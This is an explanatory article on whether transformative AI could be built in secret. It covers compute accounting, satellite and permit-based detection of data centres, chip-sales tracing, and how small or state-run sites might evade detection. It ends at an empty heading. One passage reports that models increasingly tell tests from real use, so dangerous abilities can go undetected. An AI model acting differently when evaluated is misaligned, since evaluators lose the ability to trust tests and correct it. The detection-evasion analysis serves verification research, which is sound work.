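# Could Transformative AI Be Developed in Secret? What Computing Power Reveals and What It Hides

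## What would it mean to develop transformative AI in secret?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would change the economy or the balance of power about as much as the industrial revolution did. Several large companies are openly working towards it, and governments already treat the chips it would need as strategic goods. Whether one of these companies, or an organisation nobody is watching, could build it without the rest of the world knowing affects who gets a chance to object, regulate, prepare or compete before the system exists.

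People who argue about whether transformative AI could be developed in secret often have different secrets in mind. Some mean a concealed bunker full of chips, while others mean a famous company with an unannounced model. A satellite photograph that would expose the bunker would do little to reveal the model.

### Transformative AI and AGI

The term "transformative AI" comes from the funder Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, gave it two definitions. The shorter one is AI that "precipitates" a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. The longer one includes any system that meets one of three descriptions. The first is a system that could do all the work of human scientists, unaided, in developing a technology that goes on to drive such a transition.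 The second is a system that could do, unaided and at roughly human cost, the tasks that accounted for most full-time jobs or more than half of the world's wages in 2016. The third is a system that drives the transition itself, as very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might.

The difference between the two definitions matters for secrecy. Under the short one, AI becomes transformative by changing the world, and nobody could keep a change on the scale of the industrial revolution secret for long. The longer definition depends mostly on what a system can do. A developer could have a system able to do most paid work without yet having used it for any. The useful question is whether a developer could keep such a system secret after the capability exists and before its effects arrive.

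Readers tend to underestimate how large a change "transformative" implies. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history and found that the change following the industrial revolution was much larger than the changes around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars. Software that makes office workers somewhat faster would not cause a change nearly as large as the one that followed the industrial revolution.

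Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is defined differently from transformative AI. *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, defines AGI as a system at least as good as the best human at every cognitive task. Other definitions require only human-level performance on all or almost all such tasks. Karnofsky expects that AGI would very likely count as transformative, but transformative AI need not be AGI. A system that greatly sped up one important branch of science could qualify as transformative even if it was poor at much else. A secret project could therefore develop transformative AI without matching people at everything.

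Models released in late 2026 appear to fall short of the jobs test. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* launch page describes a model that operates a computer by itself, filling in forms, updating customer records, and installing and testing software. But Epoch AI reported on its *Publications* page on 17 November 2026 that none of six models met its standard for an employee on its own real work tasks. The six included Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT‑6.2 Astra, the two models that lead its capabilities index.

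### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the development of such a model into stages. Developers first collect and clean huge amounts of text, images and other data. They then pre-train the model on billions or trillions of examples, while an algorithm adjusts its weights, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections, to reduce its mistakes. Pre-training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, people and other AI systems supply selected examples, and the developer rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. This stage needs less computing power and more labour. Finally, the developer combines the model with other software and puts it to use.

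Training is everything that produces the model from data. Inference is running the finished model, as when someone asks a chatbot a question. For most of the past decade, developers improved their models mainly by training bigger ones. More recently, as Bengio and colleagues describe, they have gained a lot by letting a model work longer on each problem, which uses more computing power at inference. A company can therefore get better results from a model it already has, without a new model to announce.

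None of these stages requires a public release. A developer can go from raw data to a working system and then use it only on its own premises, which is known as internal deployment. According to the AI Futures Project, concealment would be difficult if building AGI required the system to learn continuously from millions of customers, though the author did not expect this for systems built in the next few years.

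What the process does need is compute, the computing power used to train and run AI. People measure it in chips or as a total number of arithmetic operations, and time connects the two measures:

total operations = number of chips × operations per second per chip × seconds

AI chips differ in computing power, so analysts convert them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e). One H100e is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. The *AI Chip Sales* database from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the H100's rate, so a million of them equal about 2.3 million H100e. The conversion uses chips' specifications, and their real performance can differ. The ratio between two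 chips can also change if operations are counted in another number format.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 at 1.74 million H100e, with a 90% interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million. The estimate is based on the 1.9 gigawatts of electrical capacity that OpenAI disclosed. A separate calculation from the company's reported spending on cloud computing gave 1.64 million. At about the same time, the world had more than 15 million H100e, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a taxonomy of ways to verify AI agreements, estimates that 10,000 H100e draw about 10 megawatts continuously, or roughly one kilowatt each. This figure will fall as newer chips do more computing per watt.

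The formula also implies that a smaller fleet needs more time to do the same amount of computation. An H100 performs at most 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. At that peak rate, which real training runs do not reach, a fleet of 100,000 H100e could perform about 1.5 × 10²⁷ operations in 90 days. A fleet of 10,000 would need 900 days. A project that stays small to avoid notice must therefore stay hidden for longer, unless it does less training or finds better methods.

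### What someone could hide

The site is the building, with its chips and power supply. An undeclared site is one that its owner has not disclosed as a computing facility; it may stand beside a main road and pass for a warehouse. The project is the organised effort, with its staff, money and purpose. A covert project is one whose existence its backers conceal. The capability is what the resulting model can do.

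Knowing one of these does not settle the others. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their compute from cloud companies as of 2026, so a data centre's owner may not be the developer using it. Amazon has a large data centre in Mississippi with roughly 200,000 H100e. At least one industry analyst attributes it to Anthropic, and Epoch AI thinks Anthropic is probably, though not obviously, the only user. Outsiders know where the data centre is, who owns it and about how big it is, but they still have to infer who uses it.

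Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* estimates that computing power equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 chips had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. Such an estimate can show that chips exist without showing which buildings hold them or which projects use them.

Capability is the hardest of the three to see from outside, even when the site and project are public. Bengio and colleagues find that the public and policymakers know little about how developers build, test and safeguard most of the advanced models, and least about systems that companies use only internally. Companies have ordinary reasons to withhold this information, such as protecting trade secrets, so silence alone is poor evidence that a developer is hiding something extraordinary.

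### From whom, and for how long

Four audiences matter, because each could respond differently if it knew about the project. The public can protest, sue, or change jobs and investments. The legislature can pass laws and cut off funding. The executive branch in the country hosting the project can halt it, protect it or take it over. Rival states can speed up their own work, steal the result or threaten whoever has it.

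A project may keep its secret from some of these and share it with others. The AI Futures Project predicts this for AGI. Inside the company, only a few teams, the leadership and the security staff would know. The leaders would keep quiet for fear of public backlash, faster competition and a forced halt, but they would tell the White House because of the risk of whistleblowers. An employee who came forward might alarm an uninformed president into shutting the project down, whereas a president who already knew and approved would see the employee as a traitor. China, meanwhile, would probably find out through spying and hacking. People would then learn in nearly the reverse of the order a democracy would want, with a foreign government finding out before the home legislature, as happened with the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs.

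This forecast is based on incentives and comes from a group that campaigns for more openness. It could be wrong for a different company or a different president. A firm that feared nationalisation, for instance, would have a reason to hide its work from the executive branch too. Even so, a claim that AI is being developed in secret needs to specify from whom, because evidence that one audience knows is weak evidence about whether others do.

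How hard the secret is to keep depends as much on how long it must last as on whom it must be kept from. To keep it for three months, a developer needs no new buildings or chips. It only has to finish a model and keep quiet about it, as companies already do for some time before a launch. The AI Futures Project guesses that the release lag, the time between a developer first having a capability and the public learning of it, was typically three to nine months.

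Keeping the project secret for three years would be harder. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, even the largest data centres go from empty land to operation in under two years, so a three-year secret would have to cover construction too. Since 2024, the computing capacity that chip makers add each quarter has doubled about every nine months. If that pace lasted, quarterly additions would be sixteen times as large after three years. The developer would have to keep buying chips and hide the purchases, or its fleet would soon be small by comparison with the rest of the industry's.

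Whether three months is short depends on how long takeoff lasts. Takeoff is the passage from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it. A three-month secret could cover all of a takeoff that took weeks, but would cover only a small part of one that took years.

Four situations come up repeatedly in arguments about secret AI, and they differ on all of these counts.

| Situation | What stays hidden | From whom | For how long |
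|---|---|---|---|
| An unknown project at an unknown site | Site, project and capability | The public, the legislature and rival states; also the host executive if the project is private | Years, through construction, chip purchases and training |
| A known company with an unannounced model | Capability | The public and the legislature, perhaps the executive | Months, until a release or a leak |
| A government project known to exist, with classified results | Capability, sometimes the site | The public, most legislators, and rival states as far as security holds | Possibly years |
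| Work done in the open that nobody notices | Nothing on purpose; the capability goes unrecognised | Potentially everyone, the developer included | Until someone tests for the capability or uses it |

Bengio and colleagues give reasons to include unnoticed work here, even though nobody is keeping a secret. New capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably, and performance in tests before release does not reliably show what a model can do in practice. It has also become more common for models to distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability could pass undetected. A company could then publish everything it knew about a model without revealing that ability.

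### Two simple views

The largest AI data centres draw as much power as small cities, and Epoch AI tracks their construction using satellite images and permits. Many people conclude that AI can't be developed in secret because the buildings are too big to hide. That conclusion depends on two further assumptions. The first is that transformative AI needs compute on the scale of today's leading developers, gathered in places large enough to notice. The second is that finding a data centre is the same as finding out what the developer has made there.

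A site's electricity supply limits how many chips it can run, and the number of chips, multiplied by time, limits how large a training run it can hold. The OpenAI estimate began with little more than a power figure, and the top of its range is less than twice the bottom. Outsiders cannot see from the road whether the chips are training a new model, answering customers' questions or running experiments. How much they can infer from a site's maximum compute depends on how tightly compute limits capability. That relation changes with algorithmic progress, the improvement in methods that lowers the compute needed to reach a given capability, and developers can keep new methods secret more easily than they can hide a power line.

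## What do data centres reveal to outsiders?

Nearly all the electricity that enters a computer chip leaves it as heat. A building full of AI chips therefore has to bring in a lot of power and release the same amount of energy outdoors, as hot air or warm water, for as long as the chips run. Walls can hide the chips, so outsiders learn about AI data centres mainly from the equipment that supplies power and removes heat, and from the paperwork the owner needs before installing it.

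### From chips to megawatts

Published figures for how much power a given number of chips needs differ partly because they include different equipment. Nvidia rates the H100 at 700 watts, so 100,000 of the chips alone draw 70 megawatts. Nvidia's server for eight H100s also contains ordinary processors, memory and fans, and draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, or 1,275 watts per chip. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data centre research adds 14% for everything beyond the servers, including the equipment that links them.

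100,000 chips × 700 watts = 70 megawatts

100,000 chips × 1,275 watts × 1.14 ≈ 145 megawatts

The second figure is the IT power, which is all the electricity used by the computing equipment. Cooling and electrical losses add to this. Epoch AI assumes that a site's peak power draw is 1.2 times its IT power if a tech giant such as Google or Amazon runs it, and 1.4 times otherwise. A site with 100,000 H100s would therefore draw roughly 175 to 205 megawatts at its peak.

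The rule of thumb in *How to Catch a GPU*, 10 megawatts for 10,000 H100e, is therefore low for actual H100s, which would need nearer 15 megawatts. Figures for Colossus, the data centre that Elon Musk's company xAI built in Memphis, Tennessee, support the higher estimate. It has 200,000 GPUs (the type of chip that includes the H100) and a published capacity of 300 megawatts, or 1.5 kilowatts per GPU. These figures come from *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a study by the Federation of American Scientists, a nonprofit that has long used satellite images to follow nuclear programmes.

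For newer chips, one kilowatt per H100e is about right or even generous. The first five sites in the table below are the largest known by IT power, as listed by Epoch AI at the end of November 2026. The sixth is a Chinese site from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. The last column is power divided by compute.

| Site | Owner of the chips | IT power (MW) | Compute (H100e) | Kilowatts per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
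| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 0.84 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 | 1.27 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 | 0.81 |
| Prometheus | Meta | 676 | 770,000 | 0.88 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 | 0.83 |
| Horinger | Huawei | 170 | 81,000 | 2.10 |

A 10-megawatt site would use less than 1% as much power as Colossus 2. A site with 100,000 H100s would use about 12% as much, and a site with the same computing power in Colossus 2's newer chips would use about 7%.

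The Horinger row matters for secrecy because Huawei's Ascend chips do much less computing per watt than the best American ones. A developer with only Ascend chips would have to hide about two and a half times as much power and cooling as SpaceXAI needs for the same compute.

### Land, permits and money

Epoch AI estimates that an AI data centre costs about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, of which $26 billion is for servers and networks and $12 billion is for land, buildings and utility connections. At that rate, a 10-megawatt site costs around $380 million and Colossus 2 around $47 billion. Few organisations can pay the larger sum from their own funds. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, outside investors own part of some sites, and a company may pledge its chips as collateral for a loan, so lenders and their lawyers also know about the site.

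The buildings also take up space. Khazna, a data centre company, planned 100,000 square metres for a 100-megawatt site at Ajman in the United Arab Emirates. Clearing that much ground shows up in free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites, even though each pixel is ten metres across.

In the United States, a builder also has to apply to local authorities for building, water and air-quality permits. The air-quality permit is the most useful to outsiders. Data centres keep diesel generators in case the grid fails, and because the generators pollute, the application lists their number and size. Many local governments put these documents online, and some of them include blueprints, the number of buildings planned and the owner's name. A developer who installs gas turbines to avoid waiting for the grid needs an air permit for those too. Epoch AI expects nearly all such sites to connect to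 the grid eventually, which requires a substation, the yard of transformers where high-voltage lines come in.

Finally, a data centre leaves traces through the people who build and run it. *How to Catch a GPU* points out that smaller facilities employ fewer people and so leave fewer of these traces. Their physical traces are smaller too, and a small enough facility looks like any other commercial property.

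### How Epoch AI finds and measures a site

Epoch AI opened a public database, the Frontier Data Centers Hub, in November 2025 and now calls it AI Data Centers. Its researchers usually find candidate sites through company announcements, news reports, social media and other databases. They first heard of Amazon's sites in Madison County, Mississippi, from the *New York Times*. They then searched satellite images of the county, found a large area of freshly cleared land, and recognised the buildings on it because they matched an Amazon data centre in Indiana. They find some sites by chance, as when they were looking for part of Meta's Prometheus in an Ohio business park and came across sites belonging to Amazon and Microsoft.

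A large, flat-roofed building could be a data centre or a warehouse. To identify data centres, Epoch AI looks for the combination of cooling equipment on the roof or around the walls, a row of backup generators along the side, and a substation nearby. A warehouse of the same size is more likely to have loading bays and trucks.

The researchers then count the cooling units. They have compiled specifications for hundreds of cooling products and fitted a model that predicts a unit's capacity from its type, its floor area, and the number and width of its fans. From there:

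IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

One building at Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, for which the model gave 210.5 megawatts of cooling. A permit lists the flow of cooling water as 144,480 gallons a minute, or about 212 megawatts by the standard industry conversion. Some of this heat comes from power supplies and lighting, so an estimate of the computers' power use includes an allowance for overhead.

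The last step goes from power to chips:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (rated power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

The rated power depends on the chip model, which photographs of a roof cannot show. Where the owner has not disclosed the model, Epoch AI infers it from what the company was buying one quarter earlier. For example, it assumes that a Microsoft site that opened by the second quarter of 2025 uses Nvidia's B200. Many of the compute figures therefore depend on guesses based on purchasing records.

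Product specifications suggest that the cooling model could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. Its estimates were nearly perfect in the two cases where the researchers obtained the true cooling capacity. Where they had some other figure to compare with, such as one worked out from a known number of chips, the model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of that figure. This match is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because the researchers had adjusted the model to fit those same reference cases. Overall, Epoch AI estimates that a figure for IT power is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value four times out of five.

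Some mistakes are much larger. The researchers once mistook air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for evaporative cooling towers and got a power estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Several independent sources help to catch such errors. For the Stargate site at Abilene, Texas, which OpenAI uses, the researchers had six estimates of total power per building, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts, and settled on 147.

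### How much of the world's compute is on the map

When the hub opened, Epoch AI had located sites holding about 15% of the AI compute that chip makers had delivered worldwide. Nobody was concealing the other 85%, most of which was in places the researchers had not yet examined.

The database's share of deployed compute has risen quickly. By July 2026 it covered more than 60 sites and about 27% of deployed compute, according to *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) in the Taiwanese trade paper *DigiTimes*. In September Epoch AI put the share at 44% across 86 sites. On 3 December it was 46%, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%.

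The world's total compute was also growing over this period. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that it rose 2.6-fold in a year. If the percentages are comparable, the amount of mapped compute rose about eightfold in thirteen months. Epoch AI expanded the project and looked in more places, so coverage at any moment depends as much on how hard people search as on how secretive the builders are.

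Epoch AI's map deliberately leaves out some sites, because it starts with the largest and mostly excludes those that opened before 2024. It also has blind spots. Sites under 100 megawatts are numerous and could add up to a lot of compute. Amazon's standard building has no obvious fans outside, yet it can hold tens of thousands of the company's own Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects designs like this to become less workable as chips use more power in the same space. Outside the United States, permits are often hard to find or not public.

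At the lower end of the interval, 70% of the world's AI compute would be in buildings that the most thorough public survey has not identified, compared with about 20% at the upper end.

### Checking announcements against images

Finding a site is a separate problem from checking what its owner claims about it. The Federation of American Scientists study looked at the second problem, using two well-known sites. Its author had worked on Epoch AI's hub, so the study and the hub are not fully independent.

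Khazna announced on 15 October 2024 that it had broken ground at the first site, Ajman. A Sentinel-2 image from the previous day supports this, showing the outline of the site and a strip of disturbed earth. An image from May 2024 already shows two fenced construction yards, but an outsider could not have known from it that a data centre was coming.

Khazna also announced progress before it had happened. On 21 April 2025 it reported that the steel structures were complete, but an image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations, and the steelwork was only nearing completion in August. The study notes that the company may have meant something narrower by "steel structures". The schedule also slipped. Khazna first promised a working site by the third quarter of 2025, which the study calls aggressive because most data centres take 18 to 30 months to build. By April 2025 the company's date for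 the first phase was December 2026.

Satellite images helped outsiders estimate the power supply at Colossus. In July 2024 the Memphis utility published an image marking an 8-megawatt substation and a planned 150-megawatt one. A third substation later appeared, about as large as the second. Its size suggested that it would also supply about 150 megawatts, which matches the utility's statement of May 2025. Epoch AI's method of counting cooling units gave a wide range for the same site, 200 to 500 megawatts, which includes the true figure of around 300.

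xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines at Colossus. In the spring of 2025 an aircraft flew over the site to photograph them, and 35 were visible. The Federation of American Scientists study calls this a clear violation of the permit. After public complaints xAI began removing the extra turbines, and an image from October 2025 shows 12, when the limit was 15 permanent turbines. At the start of 2026 satellite images suggested that the company's next site, Colossus 2, had 350 megawatts of cooling, against a claimed capacity of a gigawatt, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. By late November, on Epoch AI's estimate, the site had passed a gigawatt.

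These cases are good evidence that outsiders can check a site they know about, but weaker evidence that they can find an unknown one. Both owners had publicised their sites, and in both cases the gap was between a public statement or permit and what was on the ground. The study concludes that satellite imagery is poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch, because the buildings can look too generic. Recent high-resolution pictures also cost from hundreds to several thousand dollars each, so searching widely without a lead is expensive.

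### What imagery cannot settle

In late 2024, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, two researchers who study computing power, argued that satellite images are of limited use for tracking its spread. According to the Federation of American Scientists study, their reason was that it is hard to work out the number of chips, their type or their power consumption from the images. The study acknowledges that a camera cannot see chips through a roof, but argues that images are still valuable for confirming construction and visible equipment, and for roughly estimating a site's capacity.

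Epoch AI's later results have mostly answered Heim and Pilz on power, since an estimate within a factor of 1.4 is good enough to tell a 100-megawatt site from a gigawatt one. Heim and Pilz are still right about chips. If an analyst measured 170 megawatts at Horinger without knowing whose chips were inside, Colossus 2's efficiency would imply about 200,000 H100e. Epoch AI estimates 81,000, assuming that Huawei is using its own Ascend chips. The type of chip changes the estimate by more than the usual error in the cooling model. If the chips at a Chinese site were smuggled, their type would also be the fact its owner had most reason to misstate.

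Construction pictures can help a little. For a few months before the roof goes on, the foundations are visible from above, and the Federation of American Scientists study suggests that analysts could use them to estimate how many rows of server racks the hall will hold. HotSat-2, a commercial thermal-imaging satellite that the British company SatVu launched in March 2026, has a resolution of 3.5 metres, so it could show whether a building was running, but it would not identify the chips.

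### Counting chips instead of buildings

The second method tracks chip sales rather than buildings. Only a few companies design the leading AI chips, and most of them report revenue to shareholders every quarter. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip-owner data describes how to derive a list of chip owners from those reports.

The researchers first use each company's revenue and average prices to estimate how many chips it has sold, then divide the chips among buyers. Nvidia has repeatedly said that about half of its data centre revenue comes from a handful of very large customers, but not how much each one buys. Financial analysts estimate those shares. Bloomberg's analysts, for instance, put Microsoft at 19% of Nvidia's total revenue and Meta at 9.3% through January 2025. The researchers check the results against each buyer's reported capital spending. If Meta's share of Nvidia's data centre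 sales had stayed at its 2024 level of about 11%, Nvidia chips would have made up a shrinking part of Meta's spending during 2025, even though the company was investing heavily in AI. That seemed implausible, so they raised the share to about 13%.

*How to Catch a GPU* reports that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips, or 78%, to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million went to China with no company identified, and about 3.4 million went to a mix of smaller known firms and unknown buyers. From the same accounts, Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

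These totals go out of date quickly because chip makers add more computing power each quarter than in the quarter before. Even if outsiders can still trace the same share of the total, the amount they can't trace keeps growing.

The two methods complement each other, because chips in a hidden building would still show up in the sales, and a buyer using a shell company would still need a building to house them. But the methods are not completely separate. Epoch AI estimates xAI's chips from satellite-based figures for xAI's data centres, and Amazon's partly in the same way. The researchers say they leave out the circular parts when they use the owner data to estimate what is inside a building. There is also a lag, because a chip maker books a sale when it ships to its immediate customer, often a firm that assembles servers, and the chips may not be running in a data centre until weeks or months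 later. The accounts for China leave out smuggled chips.

### China

Open sources cover China least well. Three of the 86 sites in Epoch AI's database in September were Chinese. Globaia's *The Build-out*, a visualisation of the data, attributes this to the limits of what anyone can verify from open sources and warns against treating it as a measure of where construction is happening. Customs records suggest that China's share is larger than three sites would imply. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, about 10% of the AI compute produced since 2022 has gone to China, including chips made there, and 72% has gone to the United States.

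The data centre site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is the best example of what outsiders can learn. Builders began clearing the land on 8 October 2023, after an official ceremony. By June 2025 a satellite image showed coloured smears where the fans were on some of the first building's cooling towers. The satellite records each colour a moment apart, so moving blades leave smears, and Epoch AI inferred that the building was running. In March 2026 there was water vapour above that building's towers, while a second building had no vapour and still had a crane over it. In May the second building's fans were blurred too, and cars were parked outside. By August a third building was operating, and the estimate of the site's computing power had risen from 19,000 H100e to 81,000. Twenty months before the first building ran, outsiders could have known that something large was coming.

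Horinger has only about 3% of China's compute by most estimates. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated the national total in two ways. Adding up chip shipments, smuggling reports, domestic production and access to Western cloud services gave about 2.7 million H100e. Working from how much computing China's AI services need gave 2.8 million. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the second estimate depends heavily on an assumption about what share of the national fleet is in use at any moment. It divides a minimum of about 558,000 H100e by that share, which the author set at 20%. The author's plausible range of 10% to 30% would give anything from 1.9 to 5.6 million.

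China's government publishes its own totals for national computing capacity, but they don't show outsiders how much of it could train a frontier model or where any site is. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) reports that the government's programme to move computing to the country's interior aimed for a national capacity of 300 exaflops in 2025. An exaflop is a billion billion operations a second. The official figure counts operations on 32-bit numbers, while the H100e unit counts operations on 8-bit numbers, which chips do much faster. Dividing 300 exaflops by an H100's 8-bit rate gives about 150,000 H100e for the whole country, which is plainly too few. Dividing by its 32-bit rate, about 67 trillion operations a second, gives 4.5 million, which is probably too many, because the national total includes supercomputers and ordinary data centres, and many of their machines are no use for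 training a frontier model.

### Inside the building

Even if outsiders knew every site and every chip, they still would not know who was using them. Epoch AI's list of the record-holding sites since 2024 now gives Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1, the Memphis site that xAI built, and gives both OpenAI and Microsoft for Fairwater Atlanta. A data centre's roof can look the same after its tenant changes. Epoch AI learns about most such arrangements from company statements and press reports, and notes that the deal behind a data centre is often secret, including how much of the site each customer gets.

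Outsiders know even less about the work the chips are doing. The largest cloud companies use their chips mainly to rent to other firms, to supply their own AI laboratories, and to run products such as search and advertising. Epoch AI says it is quite unclear which of these uses takes the most chips. A laboratory could also move half its chips from serving customers to research without its cooling towers looking any different. Such hidden shifts will matter if AI systems start doing the research themselves.

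Outsiders may know that a company has 770,000 H100e around one town without knowing whether it can use all of them for a single training run. Epoch AI counts buildings as one data centre if they have the same owner or operator and are within about 10 kilometres of each other, whether or not a network connects them. Average power use, at 60% to 80% of capacity, also varies too much with idle time and maintenance to show what the chips are doing.

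A model's capability is even harder for outsiders to determine. Two developers with identical data centres can end up with very different models if one has better data or uses more of its chips for training. Nothing outside the building changes when a training run succeeds, and the finished model can leave the site over an ordinary data connection.

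## How large a computing site could stay hidden?

Most of the sites on Epoch AI's map belong to companies that announced them, applied for permits, or at least made no great effort to hide them. A government or company that wanted a secret site would behave differently, and there is little public research on how well it could hide one. A site of 100,000 H100e is hard to hide, while a site of 1,000 can pass for an ordinary commercial building. Nobody has shown publicly where the limit for a determined owner lies between those two sizes.

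### Why small sites blend in

Cooling equipment is usually what reveals a data centre, and smaller sites use different equipment. Raymond Koopmanschap and Otto Barten compare sites of several sizes in *How to Catch a GPU*. A site of 10,000 H100e gives off about 10 megawatts of heat. Its owner would normally remove that heat with rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which make economic sense only above 5 to 10 megawatts. The chips would fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so an array of towers beside a small building looks unusual from above.

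The cooling equipment at a site of 1,000 H100e looks mostly ordinary. Manufacturers' standard designs for a one-megawatt data centre use air-cooled chillers, long boxes that sit on a roof or a concrete pad. Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets use the same kind. A site of 100 H100e fits inside a 12-metre container and is cooled by the kind of air-conditioning unit found on 43% of American commercial buildings.

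| Size (H100e) | Approximate power | Cooling equipment outside | If nobody is hiding the site | If the owner is hiding it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | On the scale of the large sites that Epoch AI tracks | Detectable | Hard to hide, but outsiders cannot rule it out |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual for so small a building | Mostly detectable, mainly by satellite | Outsiders cannot rule it out |
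| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like a hospital's | Much harder to detect | Harder still |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Nothing distinctive to see | Nothing distinctive to see |

Electricity records have the same weakness. A data centre draws power steadily day and night, unlike most commercial buildings. Heim and Pilz estimated in 2023 that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, probably an undercount, and inspectors could visit that many. They estimated that 10,000 to 30,000 were above 0.1 megawatts. A steady load of that size also resembles those of millions of American shops, cold stores and telephone exchanges. Even a steady 10-megawatt load is weak evidence of AI computing by itself. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines that together can draw 10,275 megawatts, an average of 75 each, and smelters and paper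 mills also run around the clock.

The table assumes one kilowatt per H100e. Ten megawatts of IT power would run about 12,000 H100e with chips as efficient as those at Colossus 2, but fewer than 5,000 with Huawei's chips.

### How good is the evidence for 10 megawatts?

Much of the evidence for drawing the line at 10 megawatts comes from one test. In 2025 Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, published a classifier designed to recognise data centres in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognised every site in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. The notes describe the smallest as a small university cluster.

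Four sites are a small sample. A classifier that spots half of all small data centres would still miss four in a row about 6% of the time (0.5⁴ = 0.0625). The sample also contains no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the true detection limit could lie anywhere in that gap. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single analysis. That analysis shows that satellites can reveal a 10-megawatt site, but not that smaller ones would stay hidden. Intelligence agencies may also have methods that no public study reflects.

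Searching a whole country is also harder than classifying a picture, because the searcher must choose which pictures to examine and deal with the false alarms. A program that wrongly flagged one building in a thousand would produce a thousand false leads in a search of a million buildings. Epoch AI's researchers start from leads instead, and 404 Media's *Researchers are hunting America for hidden datacenters* quotes them as expecting to miss some data centres that no news story, rumour or database mentions. The missed sites can be as large as about 100 megawatts, ten times Clymer's line, so a site can be large enough to recognise and still go unnoticed because nobody had a reason to look there.

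In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart judge that satellite images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from other kinds, and that it may be hard even to tell data centres from other industrial buildings. They suggest also using infrared images, because a building full of constantly running chips may stay within a narrow temperature range all day.

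### When the owner is trying to hide

Clymer's test and Epoch AI's map provide little evidence about owners who actively try to avoid detection. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders could not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, though they think sites at the upper end would be difficult to hide. They say that researchers have barely studied concealment and that the uncertainty is large. Their conclusion therefore mostly reflects a lack of knowledge, and does not mean that someone could reliably hide a site of 50,000 H100e.

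How much outsiders can learn also depends on what the host country allows. Any government can photograph another country from orbit without permission. Aircraft get a closer and more slanted view, but they need access to the airspace. Getting electricity records requires the utility's cooperation, and the records don't cover a site that generates its own power. Sensors that pick up vibration from fans and compressors have to be near the suspected building, so they can help confirm a suspicion but are little use for a search. A researcher in a friendly country with public permits can use nearly all of these methods. An outside government investigating a hostile state may have little besides satellites and spies.

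### What combining methods adds

Even methods that often fail can work well together. Suppose that satellite images, electricity records and informants would each find a particular site half the time, and that each succeeds or fails independently of the others. The site stays hidden only if all three fail:

chance of finding the site = 1 − (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.875, or 87.5%

The result depends heavily on the word "independently". Suppose instead that one site in four is in a place where all three methods fail for the same reason, such as a closed military zone with its own power plant and carefully chosen staff. Elsewhere, each method succeeds two times in three. Each method still finds half of all sites, as before, but together they do worse:

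chance of finding the site = 0.75 × (1 − 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3) ≈ 0.72, or 72%

If the three methods always succeeded or failed together, the second and third would add nothing and the chance would stay at 50%.

Different detection methods can fail for the same reason. A smaller site has less cooling equipment and a smaller electricity bill, so it is harder to find through either satellite images or power records. A government that refuses access can block aircraft, utility records and inspectors with one decision. Koopmanschap and Barten treat satellite images and power records as independent, which is reasonable for an ordinary commercial site. That assumption is least reasonable for a state-run project that has planned for both, the kind treaty inspectors would most want to find.

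### How many chips are missing?

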